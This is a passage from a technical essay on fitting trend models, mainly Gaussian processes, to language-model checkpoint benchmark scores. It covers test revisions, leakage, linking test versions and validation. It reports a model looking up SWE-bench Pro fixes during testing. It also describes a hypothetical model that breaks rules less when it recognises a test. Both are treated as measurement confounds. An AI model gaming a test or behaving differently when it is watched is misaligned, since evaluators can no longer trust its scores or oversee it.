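| Third | +3.3 | −1.8 |
| Fourth | +2.1 | −1.2 |

A team can't distinguish the two cases from the first score. At the second checkpoint, a cut-off halfway between +5.1 and −2.9 would identify the right case about 92 per cent of the time. A team that sees a surprising score should therefore test the next checkpoint before changing the kernel, or retest the same checkpoint if it can't wait.

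Other faults leave different patterns in the residuals. If the length scale is too long for early training, the early residuals stay on one side of zero for several checkpoints at a time, while the later ones look random. If it is too short, the fitted curve passes closer to the scores than it should, given the measured noise. A missing learning-rate term makes the residuals mostly positive once the rate starts to fall. When only the noise changes, the residuals stay centred on zero but are larger in one phase than in another.

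## When the test changes: new questions, new software, leaked answers and ceilings

The trend models so far assume that only the language model changes. Tests change too, because evaluators correct questions, update software and raise time limits, and answers leak onto the internet. The noise term averages zero, so a lasting shift in scores appears in the fitted ability curve. If a developer switches to harder questions at step 50,000 and every later score is 6 points lower, the curve will show the language model getting worse at that step.

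### Corrected questions

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch released a second version after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. GPT-5.2 scored 17 per cent on the old Tier 4, the hardest group, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32 per cent on the new Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. The score nearly doubled without any new training, though the two runs may have used different settings.

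Errors that make problems impossible lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. If 40 per cent of the problems have such errors, a model that could solve 10 per cent of the corrected problems would score 6 per cent on the old test, losing 4 points. A model that could solve 80 per cent would score 48 per cent, losing 32 points.

Epoch AI allows for this when it combines FrontierMath with other tests. According to its *Included benchmarks*, Epoch puts the error rate of the old Tier 4 at 40 per cent and rescales the scores so that the highest possible one counts as 100. This raises GPT-5.2's score from 17 per cent to 28. That is close to 32, but the old score came from only 48 problems, so the rescaled figure has a standard error of about 9 points.

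Errors can also raise scores. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the 731 programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30 per cent are broken. Some have hidden checks for details that the instructions never mention, so good solutions fail, while others check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The best pass rate was 80.3 per cent, so if that estimate is right, at least 10 points came from broken tasks. Removing those tasks could lower a strong model's score.

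Faults in the marking are easier to repair if the evaluator has saved the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faulty problems that Epoch dealt with in January 2026. One fault was in the marking software, so Epoch marked the saved answers again. The other was in the problem's wording, so Epoch had to rerun the models, and reran only those that had scored above 10 per cent.

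### Hardware, tools and time limits

Some tests give the model a computer and let it work through a task in many steps, so the computer is part of the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, under six limits on computing resources, keeping the tasks and the other software the same.

| Resource limit | Tasks hit by infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
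|---|---|---|
| Strict, as the test specifies | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | Within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Giving the model up to three times the specified resources mostly prevented crashes in tasks that it would have failed anyway. Resources beyond that let it use methods that would otherwise have run out of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing large software packages, which failed under a tight limit, while others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. The effect also depends on the test, and on SWE-bench five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

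Other settings also affect scores. The Decoder describes tests by Epoch in which one model scored between 74 and 80 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a science test, depending on the configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, moved scores by up to 11 points.

A token limit can start to affect scores partway through a series. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because a growing number of models were exceeding it. The old limit would have made progress look slower, since it affected only models that gave long answers. Network failures can also lower scores. Epoch marked 3 of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 answers wrong after at least ten failed attempts to get a response, which could have lowered its score by up to 6 points.

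A developer can check for such changes by rerunning one old checkpoint alongside each new batch. Its weights never change, so any lasting change in its score must come from the test. In the running example, with 500 questions and one answer to each, the difference between two runs of the old checkpoint has a standard error of 2.4 points. With ten answers per question, the standard error falls to 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of about 1.5 points.

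### Leaked answers

Test questions that enter the training data can produce a jump in score that looks like learning. Suppose a new batch of data contains 50 of the 500 questions, with answers, and the model used to get half of those 50 right. If it memorises them all, its score rises by 5 percentage points although it has become no better at the subject. The analyst can check for this by comparing the change on the 50 leaked questions with the change on the other 450. If nobody knows which questions leaked, the analyst needs questions that have never been public.

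Keeping some answers private allows a partial check for leakage. OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the old version's easier tiers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of those problems and 42 per cent of the other 53. The 10-point gap could be a sign of leakage, but it would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

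On Tier 4, the gap was reversed, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 per cent of those it did not. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown a similar pattern, with 18 and 50 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The private Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide the effect of a small leak. Comparing these gaps with those for other companies' models would help to separate leakage from difficulty.

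Models can also find answers during the test. Cursor, which makes programming software, examined Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts at SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of them. When Cursor blocked access to the code's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but blocking access lowered it by only 14. Assuming the restrictions had no effect on the other tasks, the model could therefore solve by itself about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Subtracting every copied answer would have underestimated its ability.

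### Answer formats and recognising the test

A checkpoint can lose marks because it hasn't learned how to present an answer. FrontierMath, for example, requires a Python function with a particular name, no inputs and no comments. A checkpoint that can solve 50 per cent of the problems but follows the format only 80 per cent of the time will score about 40 per cent. If later training teaches it to follow the format 98 per cent of the time, its score will rise to 49 per cent with no improvement in mathematics.

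The evaluator should count format failures separately and, where possible, grade the content of the answer. For example, Madaan and colleagues score the text of each multiple-choice option instead of its letter. Whether to count formatting as part of ability depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A user whose software needs a particular format would want to include it.

Tests of behaviour have a different problem, because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 per cent of scenarios it takes to be real and in 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10 per cent of the scenarios, the measured rate is 18.2 per cent. If a later checkpoint recognises 60 per cent, the measured rate falls to 9.2 per cent. The trend would make the model look safer, even though it still breaks the rule just as often in scenarios it takes to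 be real.

Fitting a separate curve to the recognition rate would help to explain such a fall, but not completely, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing only the unrecognised scenarios could also introduce a new bias, because they may differ between earlier and later checkpoints.

### Floors and ceilings

Even an unchanged test becomes less informative as a model approaches full marks. The table shows a model gaining one unit of ability at a time on 500 questions of equal difficulty. It uses the one-parameter item response formula and assumes fresh questions each time.

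| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Gain divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 7.7 |
| 73.1% | 88.1% | 15.0 | 6.1 |
| 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The gains in ability are equal, but the gains in score shrink because fewer wrong answers are left to correct. The last gain wouldn't be statistically significant. Fitting in log-odds restores the equal steps but can't recover the lost precision. Near the floor, gains in score start small and grow, so a weak model can improve for a long time before its score moves.

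Faulty questions lower the ceiling. If 40 per cent of the questions are impossible, accuracy levels off at 60 per cent, and an analyst who expects it to approach 100 will mistake the limit for a plateau in learning. The analyst can rescale the scores so that the guessing level becomes 0 and this ceiling becomes 100, but this also increases the noise. On a four-option test with no faulty questions, a standard error of 2.2 points becomes 3.0.

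Harder questions are the usual solution, but they take time to write and check. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) looked instead for differences in how models reach correct answers. It grouped models by the half-year of their release and treated a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. It then used only correct answers to saturated questions to predict each new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions.

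The best method had a language model compare two models' answers and judge which suggested greater ability. Across 16 models, this reduced the average squared error from 1.37 to 0.26. However, the 1.37 baseline came from predicting that each new model would be only as good as the average earlier one, which leaves out any progress. A straight line through past abilities would have been a harder baseline to beat.

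An average squared error of 0.26 means a typical error of about half a unit of ability. On the one-parameter scale, that is the difference between 50 and 62 per cent accuracy. The method could help place a new release but would be too imprecise to compare neighbouring checkpoints.

It also failed when models started to work differently. Its predictions for mathematics were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low for the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Hiding the reasoning from the judge only halved the squared error. A developer who, partway through a run, started training a model to reason could get a similarly misleading result.

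### Linking two versions of a test

If a developer has kept every checkpoint, the simplest response to a new test is to run it on all of them. When that is too expensive, or the old models are no longer available, the analyst has to link the old and new tests by putting their scores on one scale.

The first step is to score some checkpoints on both versions. Suppose that in the running example, the old and new versions each have 500 questions and three checkpoints get these scores:

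| Checkpoint | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 53 | −5 |
| B | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| C | 61 | 56 | −5 |

The average difference, or offset, is −6 points. The second step is to calculate its uncertainty. Each score has 3 squared points of prediction noise, so each difference has 6, and the average of three differences has

$$\text{standard error of the offset} = \sqrt{\frac{3 + 3}{3}} = 1.4 \text{ points}$$

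Chance differences between the questions in each version don't add to this error, because the offset is meant to include any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Small weight changes don't add to it either, since both scores in a pair come from the same weights.

The last step is to convert later scores to the old version's scale. A checkpoint that gets 60 on the new version has an estimated score of 66 on the old one. If the true offset were −7 instead of −6, the estimate for every later checkpoint would be 1 point too low, and averaging more checkpoints wouldn't remove this shared error. The next table shows how the error affects comparisons between "earlier" checkpoints, scored only on the old version, and "later" ones, scored only on the new version, as well as comparisons within each group.

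| Comparison | Standard error ignoring the offset's uncertainty | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One later checkpoint with one earlier one | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Average of 25 later checkpoints with average of 25 earlier ones | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two later checkpoints with each other | 2.4 | 2.4 |

In a Gaussian process, the analyst can add the offset as an unknown, $d$, instead of correcting the scores by hand:

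$$y_i = f(t_i) + d\,v_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 for scores on the new version and 0 for scores on the old one. If the offset $d$ has a prior standard deviation of $s_d$, the covariance between two scores on the new version increases by $s_d^2$. The uncertainty calculated for the curve then includes the uncertainty in $d$. The mathematics is the same as for a break at a known event, except that the shift is attributed to the test and left out of $f$. Checkpoints scored on both versions make it possible to distinguish a harder test from a real drop in ability at the same step, which would otherwise look almost identical.

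Ten answers to each question from the same three checkpoints would reduce the offset's standard error to 0.4 points. Thirty checkpoints answering each question once would give the same precision, also from 30,000 answers. Using more checkpoints is usually better, because the results also show whether the offset is the same for weak and strong checkpoints.

Evaluators can also link versions through shared questions. About 200 FrontierMath problems are the same in both versions, so an evaluator with saved answers could compare old and new models on those alone. The comparison would cover fewer problems, and possibly different kinds, but it wouldn't need an offset if the software and limits were also the same.

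### When the offset is not constant

A constant offset works only if the new version raises or lowers every checkpoint's score by the same number of points. Correcting impossible questions raises strong checkpoints' scores more than weak ones'. Suppose 40 per cent of the old questions were impossible and an analyst links the versions using three weak checkpoints that score 10, 15 and 20 per cent on the corrected test. They would have scored 6, 9 and 12 on the old one, so the average offset is 6 points. If a later checkpoint scores 80 on the corrected test, subtracting 6 gives an estimate of 74 on the old one, when its real score would be 48. Multiplying by 0.6 instead would give the right answer.

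Converting scores to log-odds can sometimes let a constant offset account for a change in the test. When Cursor restricted access to answers, its own model, Composer 2.5, fell 21 points, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, while Opus 4.8 fell 14 points. In log-odds, both fell by 0.92. Opus lost fewer points mostly because it started nearer the ceiling. Two models are too few to show that a constant offset would work for others.

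Rescaling the scores can't correct for a change in the test that affects two equally strong models differently. For example, more memory helps a model that installs large packages but not one that writes compact code, and a higher token limit helps only a model that was reaching the old limit. If a developer trains a model to reason at greater length, the developer can't use earlier checkpoints to predict how a higher token limit will affect later ones, and should score some of the later checkpoints on both versions of the test too.

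The analyst can let the offset depend on the score, but this takes more data. Suppose the three linking checkpoints score about 40, 50 and 60 on the new test. A straight-line offset has a standard error of 1.4 points in the middle of that range but about 5.4 points for a later checkpoint that scores 80. Linking checkpoints should therefore cover the range of scores that the analyst wants to convert.

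### Joining many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index extends linking to dozens of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The method can still compare two models that share no test. If some models have taken tests A and B and others have taken B and C, test B links A to C, so a model that took only A can be compared with one that took only C.

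The method uses the two-parameter item response formula, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty. On WeirdML, a model needs to gain about 35 index points to raise its score from 20 to 80 per cent. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, it needs only 13. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty better but covers a narrower range.

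The scores don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Those two models have no uncertainty on this scale, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

Ho and colleagues fitted the index by least squares, choosing the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian version that gives each benchmark its own noise level and lowers that level for scores near 0 and 100 per cent. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent after adjustment for guessing and known errors, because scores near the limits are weak evidence of ability. Epoch lists 59 benchmarks and 264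 models in the current fit.

Two of Epoch's choices affect trends. It takes each model's highest score from all the settings tested, which favours models that have had more attempts. On a 500-question test with a standard error of 2.2 points, the best score from four equally good settings would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Epoch also treats the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks and, for a model that has taken both, uses only the newer score. This leaves out the most direct evidence of the difference between the versions, so they are linked only through other benchmarks.

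The newest models are the hardest to place. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models have done well. Sparse links between benchmarks also cause problems. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on an Anthropic system card, says that Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Too few results link these benchmarks to the public data for Anthropic's values to be comparable with Epoch's.

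An analyst who fits a Gaussian process to index values should not treat the errors in those values as independent. If the index overestimates a benchmark's difficulty, every model tested on it will look too strong. Epoch AI's *FAQ* also notes that old models' values can shift when new results arrive. The analyst should therefore avoid mixing values downloaded on different dates. A better approach is to fit the curve directly to the benchmark scores, or to repeat the fit for many plausible sets of abilities and difficulties.

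The spacing of the scale is also debatable. Epoch describes the index as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability*, an online essay, objects that the intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions, as they do for IQ. A different formula could rank the AI models in the same order but stretch one part of the scale, which would change where progress seems to speed up.

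### One ability or several

The index reduces each model to one number. In support of this, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the index, although this is partly circular because the index uses those benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that their single number explained, on average, 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

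Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' method predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations, but that its deficit in mathematics might be narrowing.

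Such differences can distort the links between tests. If only Claude models had taken a new programming test, their high scores would make it look easier than it is. If a Gemini model of the same general ability took the test later, it would score lower than expected and fall on the index.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises the more basic objection that standard methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores often recover little more than model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose size explains 90 per cent of the variation in each of two tests, and the remaining variation in one is unrelated to that in the other. The tests would have a correlation of 0.9 across models of all sizes but zero among models of the same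 size, so the high correlation would not be evidence that they measured the same ability.

Kearns proposes a model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores, with measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard of language models, it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. It also removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. This makes the index a poor guide to whether two models of similar strength have the same skills, though it can still help compare a weak model with a much stronger one, since the stronger one is likely to be better at most things.

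All the checkpoints in one run have the same size, but the amount of training, like size, can make scores rise together. If every score rises from start to finish, the tests will be highly correlated over the whole run, even if each depends on a different skill. Differences between the tests may appear only later, as they did when Olmo 3's longer reinforcement learning improved instruction following but not general chat.

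A trend model can allow for both possibilities by giving every test a shared curve and a curve of its own:

$$f_k(t) = g(t) + h_k(t)$$

Here $g$ is the ability common to all the tests and $h_k$ is the part specific to test $k$. If the shared curve has a variance of 16 and each specific curve has a variance of 9, the curves for any two tests have a correlation of 16/25, or 0.64, at the same checkpoint. Setting the specific variance to zero gives a single ability, and setting the shared variance to zero gives an unrelated curve for each test. Scores from only two or three tests give little information about the ratio of shared to specific variance, so the analyst should take that ratio from earlier runs or report a separate curve for each test.

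## Checking the curve against simpler methods

A Gaussian process always produces a curve with an interval around it, even when the kernel or the noise variance is wrong. The analyst therefore has to check whether the intervals are wide enough and whether a simpler method would have done as well.

### Simulating a known curve

The first check uses simulated data. The analyst draws a true ability curve, generates scores from it with realistic noise, fits the trend model and records whether the 95 per cent interval contains the true value at each checkpoint. Repeating this 1,000 times estimates how often the interval contains the true value at a given checkpoint, to within about 0.7 percentage points. If the analyst normally estimates the length scale from the scores, it should be re-estimated for every simulated series, because errors in that estimate can also make the intervals too narrow.

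The simulation has to include the kinds of noise that the trend model might have left out. In the running example, intervals that assume independent noise contain the true average of 25 checkpoints about 95 per cent of the time if the simulated noise is independent, but only about 45 per cent of the time if every checkpoint answers the same questions.

The shape of the simulated curve matters just as much. The next table applies the random-walk filter, with an update weight of 0.36, to a run that is flat except for one 8-point jump.

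| Checkpoint | How often the 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|
| Long before the jump | 99% |
| First after the jump | 1% |
| Second after | 26% |
| Third after | 69% |
| Fourth after | 89% |
| Average over 30 checkpoints | 92% |

The interval's average success rate looks acceptable, but the interval almost always fails just after the model changes, so the analyst should calculate the rate separately for each position on the curve. Even a thorough simulation can't show whether real training resembles the simulated curves.

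### Hiding blocks of checkpoints

The second check uses real scores. The analyst hides some checkpoints, fits the curve to the others and predicts the hidden scores. Hiding one checkpoint at a time makes the test too easy when errors last for several checkpoints, so it is better to hide a block of consecutive checkpoints longer than any such error is likely to last.

A block in the middle of the run tests how well the model fills gaps, and a block at the end tests how well it forecasts. In the random-walk example, with a step variance of 1 and a noise variance of 5, the typical prediction errors would be:

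| Hidden checkpoints | Typical error in predicting the score |
|---|---|
| One in the middle of the run | 2.5 points |
| Five in the middle, error for the central one | 2.7 points |
| The last five, error for the final one | 3.4 points |

Even the true curve would have a typical error of 2.2 points, because the held-out scores are noisy too. These scores therefore do little to distinguish a good curve from an excellent one, unless the evaluator has collected repeated answers for the held-out checkpoints.

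The analyst should also check the predicted uncertainty by dividing each squared prediction error by its predicted variance, as Bermon and colleagues do. This ratio should average about 1. With 30 independent errors, chance alone could put the average anywhere between about 0.56 and 1.57, so the check would reveal only severe overconfidence.

A Gaussian process can predict well without giving useful uncertainty intervals. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2026) reports Gaussian processes that explained 92.6 and 96.9 per cent of the variation in two properties of magnets. However, the predictions with the largest stated uncertainty weren't the ones with the largest errors, and the paper called the uncertainty estimates meaningless for the task.

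Predicting held-out scores on the same questions does not test whether the curve matches the model's true ability. Suppose the 500 questions happen to suit the model and raise every score by 3 points. The fitted curve will be 3 points too high, but so will the held-out scores, so the comparison won't reveal the error. The same happens if the model memorised some answers before the first checkpoint in the series.

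### Rescoring on new questions

The evaluator has to give some checkpoints new questions to find errors that every score shares. Comparing score levels on the old and new questions is a weak check, because the two sets differ by chance. With 500 questions of the same kind in each set, these differences give the gap between the scores a standard error of 2 points, however many times the model answers each question.

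Comparing the rise between an early and a late checkpoint works better, because much of the effect of each question set cancels out. Suppose leaked answers to the old questions added 5 points to the later checkpoint's score on them. With one answer per question, the difference between the rise on the old questions and the rise on the new ones has a standard error of 3.6 points, so the leak would be hard to detect. With ten answers per question, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, and the leak would be easy to detect.

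This check can reveal leaked answers and progress limited to the original questions, but not a weakness that both tests share, such as an answer format the model learns during training.

### Looking at the residuals

Residuals are easy to inspect and can reveal a curve that is too stiff or noise that changes during the run, but not an error that shifts the whole series, because the curve shifts with it.

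Small residuals are also a poor reason to prefer one curve to another. *Task Specialization Fine-Tuning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* compares several formulas for predicting a model's progress on vehicle-routing problems. The table gives the average squared error of four of them:

| Curve | Scores used in the fit | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.028 | 0.104 |
| Piecewise linear | 0.015 | 0.147 |
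| Quadratic | 0.027 | 0.565 |
| Quartic | 0.015 | 11.1 |

The quartic curve had the smallest residuals and made by far the worst forecasts.

### How Gaussian processes have performed

The same study contains the most direct test of a Gaussian process against a simpler curve. To divide a training budget among several specialised copies of one model, the researchers had to forecast how well each copy would do on each task after more training. They tried an exponential curve, a Gaussian process with a mean of zero, and a hybrid in which a Gaussian process models the departures from the exponential.

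The researchers compared the three methods on 1,000 routing tasks that differed in vehicle capacity and how customers were spread out. A task counted as solved if the model's routes were within 1.25 per cent of those found by a strong conventional solver. The researchers evaluated the model after every unit of training and used the results so far to predict which tasks it would solve 50 units later.

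The exponential consistently identified more of those tasks than the Gaussian process, whose forecasts became unstable far beyond the data. The hybrid did about as well as the exponential but took much more computing. The choice of mean function mattered a great deal, as expected for forecasts so far past the last score.

The result is a reason for caution about long forecasts, but it provides little evidence about estimating a checkpoint when those before and after it already have scores. It also comes from models with 1.27 million weights that plan delivery routes. The researchers also trained copies of a language model with four billion weights by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. Budgets based on exponential forecasts reached the target score on five of nine benchmarks, compared with three for the best competing method, but the researchers didn't try a Gaussian process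 on the language model.

A curve that forecasts poorly can also lead to good decisions. On a simulated walking robot, a cubic curve's average squared error on later scores was about 1,500 times that of the exponential. Yet 89.7 per cent of the tasks were solved with budgets based on the cubic, against 88.4 per cent with budgets based on the exponential.

Gaussian processes have done better when they could learn from related curves. Schram and colleagues hid the loss curves of the five largest language models in their collection and predicted them from those of smaller ones. Their average error was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for another Gaussian process and 2.70 for a neural network that normally learns from many more curves. *Scaling Gaussian Processes for Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Structure* (2024) reports that a Gaussian process matched a specialised neural network by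 modelling many runs and their settings together.

The uncertainty estimates were less dependable. Schram and colleagues scored them with the negative log predictive density, which is high when results fall far outside narrow intervals. In their hardest split, the typical error was about 0.17. A normal forecast with that standard deviation would score about −0.3, but their model averaged 2.6, so its intervals were probably much too narrow in some runs. When they hid only the five largest models and grouped the curves by number of layers, the score was −0.9, about right for the size of the errors.

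These studies predict loss or routing performance. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that fits a Gaussian process to benchmark scores from a language model's checkpoints and tests the result. The case for using Gaussian processes this way rests on the mathematics and on their record in other fields.

### Forecasting from the start of a run

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of forecasting methods for training runs. Its main results don't include a Gaussian process, but the comparison shows what any trend model must beat. The study collected 682 real runs and tested how well each method could predict eight later points from the first 20 per cent of a run. Its skill score is 0 for a method that repeats the last value and 1 for a perfect one.

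| Runs | Best curve-fitting method | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Mostly rewards, in reinforcement learning | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Runs that members of the public had uploaded | 0.07 | 0.31 |

The curve-fitting method in the first row is a neural network trained on simulated learning curves. The language models could also read each run's settings, description and code. On the noisy reward curves, curve fitting reduced the error by only 13 per cent compared with repeating the last value. Benchmark scores are often noisy too, so analysts should compare the trend model with that simple rule before forecasting them.

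Reinforcement learning is sometimes easier to predict. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a parametric curve to the first 30 per cent of each run, and the curve closely matched the rest. The study applied one family of formulas to its own consistently run experiments, whereas Zhao and colleagues collected runs from more than 20 sources.

### Averaging scores and changing the measure

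The simplest rival to a trend model is the average of the last few scores. Heineman and colleagues tested it on the choice between training datasets. They took existing small and large models, trained on 25 different datasets, and counted how often the small models put a pair of datasets in the same order as the large ones did. They call this percentage decision accuracy. For the average of 30 benchmarks, it was:

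| Scores averaged over the final checkpoints | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither model's | 68.9% |
| The large models' only | 69.5% |
| The small models' only | 70.7% |
| Both | 71.3% |

The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so averaging corrected about seven decisions. That is a small gain, but it takes almost no extra work if the developer has already scored those checkpoints. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict a large model's score, averaging also reduced the error on 20 of 30 benchmarks. For the average of six mathematics tests, the error fell from 11.3 to 2.3 per cent.

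Scoring by bits per byte instead of accuracy made a larger difference. It raised the signal-to-noise ratio of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 1.2 to 7.0, and decision accuracy on that test from 46 to 77 per cent. Across all the benchmarks, it improved decision accuracy in 90 per cent of cases and reduced the error in predicting a large model's score in 73 per cent. But on Jeopardy, a quiz test, that error rose from 3.5 to 18.6 per cent, so a developer should check each test before switching.

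Heineman and colleagues also tried dropping noisy parts of a test. On MMLU, the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. A smaller test can therefore be more useful than a larger one, although it covers less of what the full test was meant to measure.

### Choosing questions to suit each checkpoint

Hofmann and colleagues call their method of matching questions to each checkpoint's ability Fluid Benchmarking. The table gives the total up-and-down movement of a run's scores divided by their net change, averaged over six models and six benchmarks:

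| Questions per benchmark | Accuracy on random questions | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

The improvement came from the choice of questions. With 500 random questions, converting accuracy to ability gave 10.9, slightly worse than plain accuracy.

Accuracy on the full benchmarks gave 23.8, which is odd because longer tests should be less noisy. The measure divides by the net change, so a few runs that ended near where they began could dominate the average. The comparison with full benchmarks may therefore make Fluid Benchmarking look better than it is.

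The method also gives each ability estimate a standard error, so an evaluator can stop asking questions once the estimate is precise enough. For one model on HellaSwag, that took about 20 questions at the start of training and more than 80 midway through. The standard error doesn't account for errors in the question difficulties, which are estimated from other models' results.

A steadier curve can still be wrong. One model in the study, Amber-6.7B, became less truthful during training according to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But when Hofmann and colleagues used a single ability scale for all six benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose. The single scale gave more weight to the questions that followed the general upward trend, which hid a real decline.

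### Merged checkpoints and repeated answers

In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues combined two ways of steadying a curve. They merged the weights of the last five checkpoints, then gave the merged model 16 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt succeeded. For their largest model, the average consistency of progress on four mathematics and programming tests rose from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means every checkpoint scored higher than all earlier ones. Merging alone gave 0.73 and repeated attempts alone gave 0.72.

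Counting any success does more than reduce noise, because it changes what the score measures. A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving each question on one attempt would score 56 per cent with 16 attempts. At a 50 per cent chance it would score almost 100, so further improvement would be invisible. Averaging the 16 results keeps the original meaning. The table compares the consistency of the two scores with that of a single answer made from the model's most likely words:

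| Score | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single most likely answer | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Average of 16 answers | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Any of 16 answers correct | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded worked best on all four tests. But it lowered consistency on multiple-choice questions, because a model with several attempts is likely to guess the right option. With four attempts, consistency on CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, fell to 0.30, compared with 0.91 when only the model's most likely answer was used.

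Wang and colleagues also checked the scores against a later result, which is stronger evidence than a smooth curve. They trained 12 small models in different ways, ranked them, then fine-tuned them all identically. When the models were scored on single answers, fine-tuning reversed the order of half of the 66 pairs, so the ranking predicted the later order no better than chance. When they were scored on 16 attempts, it reversed 15 pairs, or 23 per cent.

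Merging works only if the checkpoints are close together. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) merged Baichuan2 checkpoints from 1,980 and 2,200 billion tokens and scored 56.7 per cent on C-Eval, another Chinese knowledge test, compared with 55.0 for the later checkpoint alone. Merging the later checkpoint with one from 220 billion tokens gave 25.3 per cent, close to the early checkpoint's own score.

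Merging checkpoints doesn't guarantee a gain, even when they are close together. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), merging checkpoints from the end of training slightly improved the German results and slightly worsened the English ones. The developers kept the unmerged checkpoint. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA chose a model merged over 500 billion tokens as the starting point for later training, so the merged score applied to the model it went on to use.

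### Cost, assumptions and uncertainty

Fitting a Gaussian process to a checkpoint series takes little compute. In *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026), typical fits to 20 or 80 data points took between 1.5 and 7 seconds. By comparison, testing 30 checkpoints on 500 questions, with ten answers per question, requires generating 150,000 answers.

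| Method | Extra cost | Main assumption | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of recent scores | None | Ability is constant over the window | Standard error, if the noise is independent |
| Exponential moving average | None | Ability changes at a steady pace relative to the noise | Only with the random-walk model behind it |
| Parametric curve | Seconds | The formula has the right shape | Interval, if the formula is right |
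| Gaussian process | Seconds, plus a pilot to measure the noise | The kernel and noise terms are right | Interval for the whole curve |
| Bits per byte | One pass over each correct answer | More probable answers mean greater ability | None by itself |
| Fluid Benchmarking | Results from many other models | Questions are equally hard for finished and half-trained models | Standard error for each checkpoint |
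| Merged checkpoints | Another evaluation for each merged model | The weights are close together | None by itself |
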